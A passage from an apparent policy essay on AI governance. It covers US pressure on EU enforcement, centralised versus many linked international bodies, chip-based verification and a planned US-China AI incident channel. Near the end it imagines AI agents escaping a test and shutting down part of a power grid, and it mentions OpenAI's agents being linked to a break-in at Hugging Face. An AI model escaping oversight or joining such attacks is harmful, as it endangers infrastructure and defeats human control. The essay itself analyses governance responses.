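The US government has also tried to influence how the EU enforces its laws. A White House memorandum of February 2025, *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion and Unfair Fines and Penalties*, threatened tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and regulations. In April 2025, Bloomberg reported that the US mission in Brussels had written to the Commission to oppose the draft Code of Practice. That December, after the Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million,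 the US Trade Representative named European companies, including the AI developer Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions in America. A week later the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, from entering the United States.

Most of these tariff threats concerned social media, competition law and taxes, but they would also work against AI rules. The EU sold more than €500 billion worth of goods to the United States in 2024. One extra percentage point of tariff on that trade would come to about €5 billion a year, 25 times a €200 million fine on an AI developer. Carmakers and winemakers would pay much of it, so the Commission would face complaints from European industries that have nothing to do with AI.

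The effect of the pressure is hard to judge. The EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk AI systems, but many European companies also wanted the delay, and the technical standards were late. The Commission published the Code of Practice despite the American letter, and by October 2026 it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The first large fine on an American AI developer would be a better test. Even then, if officials decide not to open an investigation, there is no public record of that choice, whereas preemption happens in a statute that anyone can read and challenge.

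### Useful conflict and rules of priority

Some conflict between authorities is useful, because when they disagree in public, each has to give reasons, and a mistake by one of them is easier to find. Judge Lin's ruling blocked a president and a defence secretary, which is part of a court's role. Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 overrode the state legislature, and a different law followed a year later.

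A conflict between authorities does more damage when the one that prevails removes a protection without replacing it, or when nobody independent can review its decision. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked state rules without offering federal rules to replace them. The June export order gave some protection and lasted less than three weeks, but no judge examined it beforehand. The appeals court reviewed the Pentagon's designation, but Anthropic waited more than six months for the decision while the designation stayed in force.

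Clear rules of priority could settle some of these disputes in advance. The simplest would be to apply the stricter safety rule unless a higher authority has clearly decided otherwise. This works for reporting deadlines and audits, where it is easy to tell which rule is stricter. It does not work if one law requires a developer to publish its test results and another requires it to keep them secret, because both may be meant to protect the public. It also would not have settled the Pentagon dispute, in which each side said the other's position endangered people.

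Bullock's one-for-one trade is a sensible rule for federal and state law, but a state rule should lapse only when its federal replacement takes effect. If Congress immediately suspended state audit laws for three years, and a federal agency took 18 months to write its own audit rules, developers would go without required audits for the first half of that period.

Congress could let officials drop an AI supplier for any reason but allow wider penalties only for sabotage, deception or breach of contract. That is close to Henderson's reading of the 2018 act. Officials who suspected a supplier but could not prove bad intent could still keep its models out of their own systems through ordinary purchasing decisions, but they could not use its other customers to force it to change its terms.

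An emergency order to withdraw a model should be quick to issue and hard to prolong. If such orders expired after 14 days unless a judge extended them, the government would have had to justify the June order in court by June 26. The judge would need access to secret evidence and enough technical help to understand it. A government that could explain why a model was dangerous would lose little under this rule, but one that was right about the danger and could not explain why might have to let the model return.

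No court has authority over both the United States and the EU, so they would have to agree by treaty on whose decisions take priority or settle for prior notice. The June draft directed two federal agencies to form coalitions with allied governments on AI research and technical standards, which could provide a forum for such an agreement. Even a day's warning before a model was withdrawn would let European officials tell hospitals and banks to prepare a substitute. The American government might refuse to give that warning, because if it leaked, attackers would learn that they had one day left to use the model.

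## One central authority or many linked ones

For a warning to get from Washington to Brussels, someone must have a duty to send it. No institution has authority over all the bodies that make AI rules, so either those bodies set up links with each other or governments create an institution to link them. Governments have faced the same choice over trade, the climate and nuclear weapons, and most arguments about how to make it for AI draw on those cases.

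### Regime complexes, polycentric governance and fragmentation

A regime is a set of principles, rules and procedures that countries expect one another to follow on a subject such as trade. Raustiala and Victor's *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004) defines a regime complex as "a collective of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical regimes". The rules of one regime rarely fit closely with the overlapping rules of another. International AI governance matches this description because the OECD, the United Nations and the EU all work on it and none of them can overrule the others.

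Polycentric governance is governance by many formally independent centres of decision. The idea began with research on American cities, and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom later applied it to shared natural resources. Her 2009 Nobel lecture, published as *Beyond Markets and States*, reports that evidence from irrigation systems in Nepal and forests around the world casts doubt on the assumption that governments always manage such resources better than the people who use them. In experiments, simply letting participants talk to each other reduced overuse, which game theory had not predicted.

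Neither term implies that the arrangement works. Separate bodies form a system, rather than a fragmented group, if they change their rules in response to one another, even if nobody directs them. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) gives an example from environmental law. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged companies to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. This conflicted with the aims of climate negotiators, and governments took nearly three decades to amend the treaty.

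The same criterion works for AI. Suppose British testers discover that models can recognise a common safety test. The British and American institutes are adjusting to each other if the Americans then replace the test, but not if they keep using it for a year, even if the two meet often. Cihon and colleagues suggest monitoring whether the various bodies' rules contradict each other, whether the bodies take steps to coordinate, and whether they fill gaps on their own initiative.

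### The case for many linked bodies

In 2023 OpenAI's founders proposed a body for superintelligence modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, and the UN secretary-general supported the idea. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, report that the search for a single institution had faded within a year. They think several bodies suit AI better because the work divides naturally into separate tasks. Different bodies could summarise research, inspect data centres and finance computing in poor countries, each with only the powers its task requires.

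Membership can also vary with the task. Every country has a stake in how the benefits of AI are shared, but only a few allies may trust each other enough to compare tests of AI systems' hacking ability. Governments can also begin with informal agreements instead of waiting years for a treaty.

*Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) puts more weight on rivalry. Countries that see AI as a source of military and economic advantage have little reason to trust each other's promises. With several forums, work can continue in one while another is deadlocked. Climate policy took this route after the Copenhagen conference failed in 2009, when attention moved from a single global agreement to action by states, local governments and companies.

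Roberts and colleagues accept that the present arrangement for AI is weak. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but fewer than a quarter went on to work with the agency to put it into practice. Roberts and colleagues propose agreeing on common goals, sharing more information, forming partnerships between institutions and setting up ways to resolve conflicts, with new institutions coming second.

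Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, compare good AI governance to the internet, a "network of networks" in which data can take another path if one fails. They see duplicate efforts in such a system as experiments, some of which will succeed. The comparison partly weakens their case, because the internet's independent networks can connect only by following common technical protocols, and AI regulators have nothing as widely accepted. They also acknowledge that engineers had to add much of the internet's security later, which would be a dangerous way to handle AGI.

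### The case for one body

Cihon and colleagues weigh both sides without endorsing a central body, but they describe its advantages well. The World Trade Organization has so much influence that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. A single AI body could have similar influence. It would also need only one team of scarce technical experts, and a small country could send a delegate to one meeting instead of ten.

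One body would also leave less room for forum shopping, in which a country takes an issue to whichever institution it expects to favour its interests. This differs from regulatory arbitrage because it moves the rule-making rather than the regulated activity. Rich countries did this with intellectual property. They resisted attempts to handle it in the UN's trade and development conference and pushed it first to a specialised UN agency and then to the WTO, despite protests from developing countries.

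The best argument for central authority is that it could keep rivals from racing each other. Amodei's proposed waiting period works only if rivals wait too, and separate bodies with different members cannot guarantee that.

*Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) describes a possible central authority. A treaty under the United Nations would ban unauthorised AGI development. The organisation would track powerful chips and inspect high-risk facilities every quarter. Violators could face fines, loss of access to computing power or criminal prosecution. Countries with advanced AI would start with 100 votes each, others with 50 or 25, and no coalition could hold more than 40% of the total.

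The details show how hard this is. Critical decisions would need two thirds of the votes, so a bloc with 40% could block any of them. The organisation would rely on the UN Security Council to act against a government that broke the rules, but the United States and China each have a veto there. One of the proposal's technical markers of AGI is a training run of more than 1,000 petaflop-days, about 8.6 × 10^22 operations. The EU's guidelines use a higher figure, 10^23, just to identify a general-purpose model. Members could raise the proposal's threshold, but until they did, the organisation would be policing fairly ordinary models.

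### Slowness, capture and the cost of choice

Christoph expects the organisation to take five to seven years to become fully operational, which may be optimistic. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in eight months, but the trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months.

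A central body also gives lobbyists a single target, and Roberts and colleagues think industry could capture an AI agency more easily than the IAEA because technology companies have so much money at stake. Having many separate forums doesn't solve this problem, because large companies can afford to send people to all of them and campaign groups can't. Cihon and colleagues add that a regime complex fails as a whole only if all its parts fail at once, but parts that rely on the same experts and tests could fail together.

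Strict rules may also discourage countries from joining a treaty. Suppose each of ten countries has a 10% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. A strict treaty would cut each member's risk to 2%, but only five countries would join. All ten would accept looser rules that cut the risk to 7%.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|
| No agreement | 65% |
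| Loose rules for all ten | 52% |
| Strict treaty for five, nothing for the rest | 47% |
| Strict treaty for five, loose rules for the rest | 37% |
| The same, but three of the five switch to the loose rules | 46% |

Flexible membership gives the best result in this example, as Klein and Patrick would expect. But if three countries choose the looser option over the strict treaty, flexible membership loses nearly all of its advantage over the treaty alone. The case for many bodies therefore depends on whether a weaker forum attracts countries that would otherwise have joined nothing or countries that would have accepted stricter rules.

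Forum shopping can also help. When talks on landmines stalled, campaigners and willing governments moved them to another forum and produced the Ottawa Treaty. Cihon and colleagues conclude that the overall effect of forum shopping on AI is uncertain, and warn that the real obstacle may be rivalry between great powers, which no institutional structure can remove.

### Many declarations and little authority

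Luciano Floridi, who co-wrote the 2024 article with Roberts, has since become more critical of decentralised governance. In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* (2026), he argues that AI governance produces norms faster than it produces institutions with influence. Governments promised cooperation at Bletchley in 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. Each new declaration loses value when nobody enforces the earlier ones, as banknotes do when a central bank prints too many. The public may also assume that someone is in charge, which reduces the pressure for binding law.

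Floridi distinguishes declarations that lead towards binding rules from those that replace them. The first kind should have an expiry or review date, a timetable for a binding successor, duties for named actors, and some monitoring. Floridi finds none of these in the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris or New Delhi texts, and considers only the OECD principles a partial exception.

This argument is too harsh on the Seoul summit. Sixteen months after developers promised there to publish safety frameworks, California passed a law requiring large developers to do so. Floridi says evidence that declarations make binding agreements more likely would disprove the argument. One state law is far from enough evidence, because California might have acted anyway and its law binds no other government. But it suggests that Floridi's test leaves out declarations that lead to binding rules at a different level of government.

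The objection to polycentric governance is stronger. According to Floridi, such governance tends to succeed when participants have compatible goals, monitor each other and can impose gradually tougher sanctions. Villagers who share an irrigation canal meet constantly and can see who takes too much water, but the United States and China meet rarely, want different things and cannot see what happens in each other's laboratories.

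Floridi wants an institution with a clear mandate to act, expertise from several fields, and consequences for breaking the rules. National authorities that recognise each other's decisions could meet these criteria without a single world regulator, and rivals might agree on a narrow matter such as catastrophic risk. Cihon and colleagues likewise think a well-designed body could help with a limited set of issues. The two camps are therefore closer than a choice between one authority and many implies. A central authority makes most sense where one country's failure can harm everyone, as with a limit on the most dangerous training. The case for it is weakest where mistakes stay local, as with hospital software.

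### A three-stage design based on chips

Governments would agree to limit training only if they could check that others obeyed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses twenty ways to use chips and data centres for such checks, separate from the twenty inference mechanisms in *Beyond Training*. Roberts and colleagues doubt that nuclear-style control suits AI, partly because they think AI lacks the same physical bottlenecks. But the most advanced chips may well be such a bottleneck, because as of 2023 the Taiwanese company TSMC dominated their manufacture and only Samsung and Intel also made them.

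Ansari arranges the mechanisms in three stages.

| Stage | Main tools | Existing model | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Cloud companies' usage records, customer identity checks, licences for large training runs | Rules against money laundering | Mostly usable now |
| Bilateral enforcement | Export controls, tracking of chips, remote checks on the software they run | US controls on chip sales to China | Partly in use |
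| Multilateral verification | Chips that count their own calculations, proof of how a company trained a model, inspections | Nuclear inspections | Six to eight years away or more |

In this design, each stage builds on the one before. If a data centre's owner secretly moves 100 of the 10,000 chips on its official list, an inspector who asks to see 300 chips picked at random from that list has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Without the list, the inspector could count the chips in the building but could not tell whether any were missing. Domestic regulation has to produce that list. Bilateral tracking can then show whether the chips are still where they are listed, and international inspectors can concentrate on what the chips have computed.

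Governments can agree on the stages one at a time, but research for the last stage has to begin during the first because the schedule is tight. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to measure their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Work that began in April 2026 would finish between late 2031 and spring 2034. By then, chipmaking may no longer be concentrated enough for a few governments to require such features. Ansari expects this to happen in about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and 2036 in an optimistic one. If engineers waited three years for a bilateral agreement before starting, even the fastest schedule would finish after 2032.

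Ansari argues that nuclear governance developed in a similar order, with agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union coming before the multilateral Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The dates only partly support this. The two countries set up their hotline in 1963 but did not agree to limit strategic weapons until 1972. Governments had created the IAEA in 1957, before either agreement, although Roberts and colleagues note that it gained substantial powers only after the treaty. Governments could follow the IAEA's example by founding a small AI inspectorate early and strengthening it when a treaty becomes possible.

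AI also differs from nuclear technology. Border guards can detect radioactive material but not the purpose of a chip, and a thief can copy a trained model but not uranium. Startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers inside a model) on computers spread across continents, so training may not always need a large building that inspectors can find. It is unclear whether models trained this way can keep up with the strongest ones.

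The middle stage has a political weakness. Ansari calls it bilateral, but its main working example is American export controls, which one country imposes on another. Roberts and colleagues report that a Chinese delegate told the UN Security Council that these controls undermined the prospects for cooperation. Remote disablement, which would let someone switch off a chip after selling it, would cause more resentment if only the US government controlled it. A tool that enforces the second stage could thus make governments lose the consent they need for the third. Ansari points to a possible remedy, requiring approval from a majority of a group of governments, but nobody has built such a system.

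### What links the layers now

The network of government testing institutes, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, mainly develops common test methods. It cannot require developers to submit models or governments to share their findings.

The OECD collects reports from developers that take part in the G7's Hiroshima process, a voluntary code of conduct. OpenAI's 2025 transparency report came from this process. Developers answer the same questions, which makes them easier to compare, but companies can choose not to take part.

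The UN General Assembly established a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. Floridi rates the panel fairly well for combining knowledge from different fields, but the panel is advisory and cannot compel anyone to disclose information. The dialogue lets countries discuss rules but gives them no power to impose any.

The most important new link is between the United States and China. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that the two countries agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to hold a new round of AI safety talks. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe a September proposal for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

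The presidents then met in Washington. According to *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. But each government published a statement announcing a dialogue and an incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The American statement refers to "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the Chinese statement refers to AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. On November 12, the governments were still developing the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. They also planned to exchange good practice in testing advanced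 models.

| Link | Exchanges information | Aligns rules | Can compel anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of testing institutes | Yes, mainly about methods | Test methods, not laws | No |
| OECD reporting | Yes, from companies that volunteer | Common questions and principles | No |
| UN scientific panel | Yes, summaries of research | No | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | Yes, through discussion | Not directly | No |
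| US-China dialogue | Yes, views on risks and benefits | No | No |
| US-China incident channel | Planned | No | No |

The incident channel could still prevent a disaster without forcing anyone to act. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test and shut down part of a Chinese power grid. Officials in Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government. A quick message through the channel could stop them from retaliating, if they believed it. Ostrom's experiments give some reason to expect talking to help, but the participants were not military rivals. The former officials in Chow's report value the talks partly for what they reveal about China's vulnerabilities, and Chinese officials who know this may decide to say less.

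The channel also depends on domestic rules, because American officials can pass on only what they know. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face, and even then no AI law clearly required it to tell the authorities. In the first week of that attack, officials in Washington would have had no warning to send over a hotline between the two capitals.
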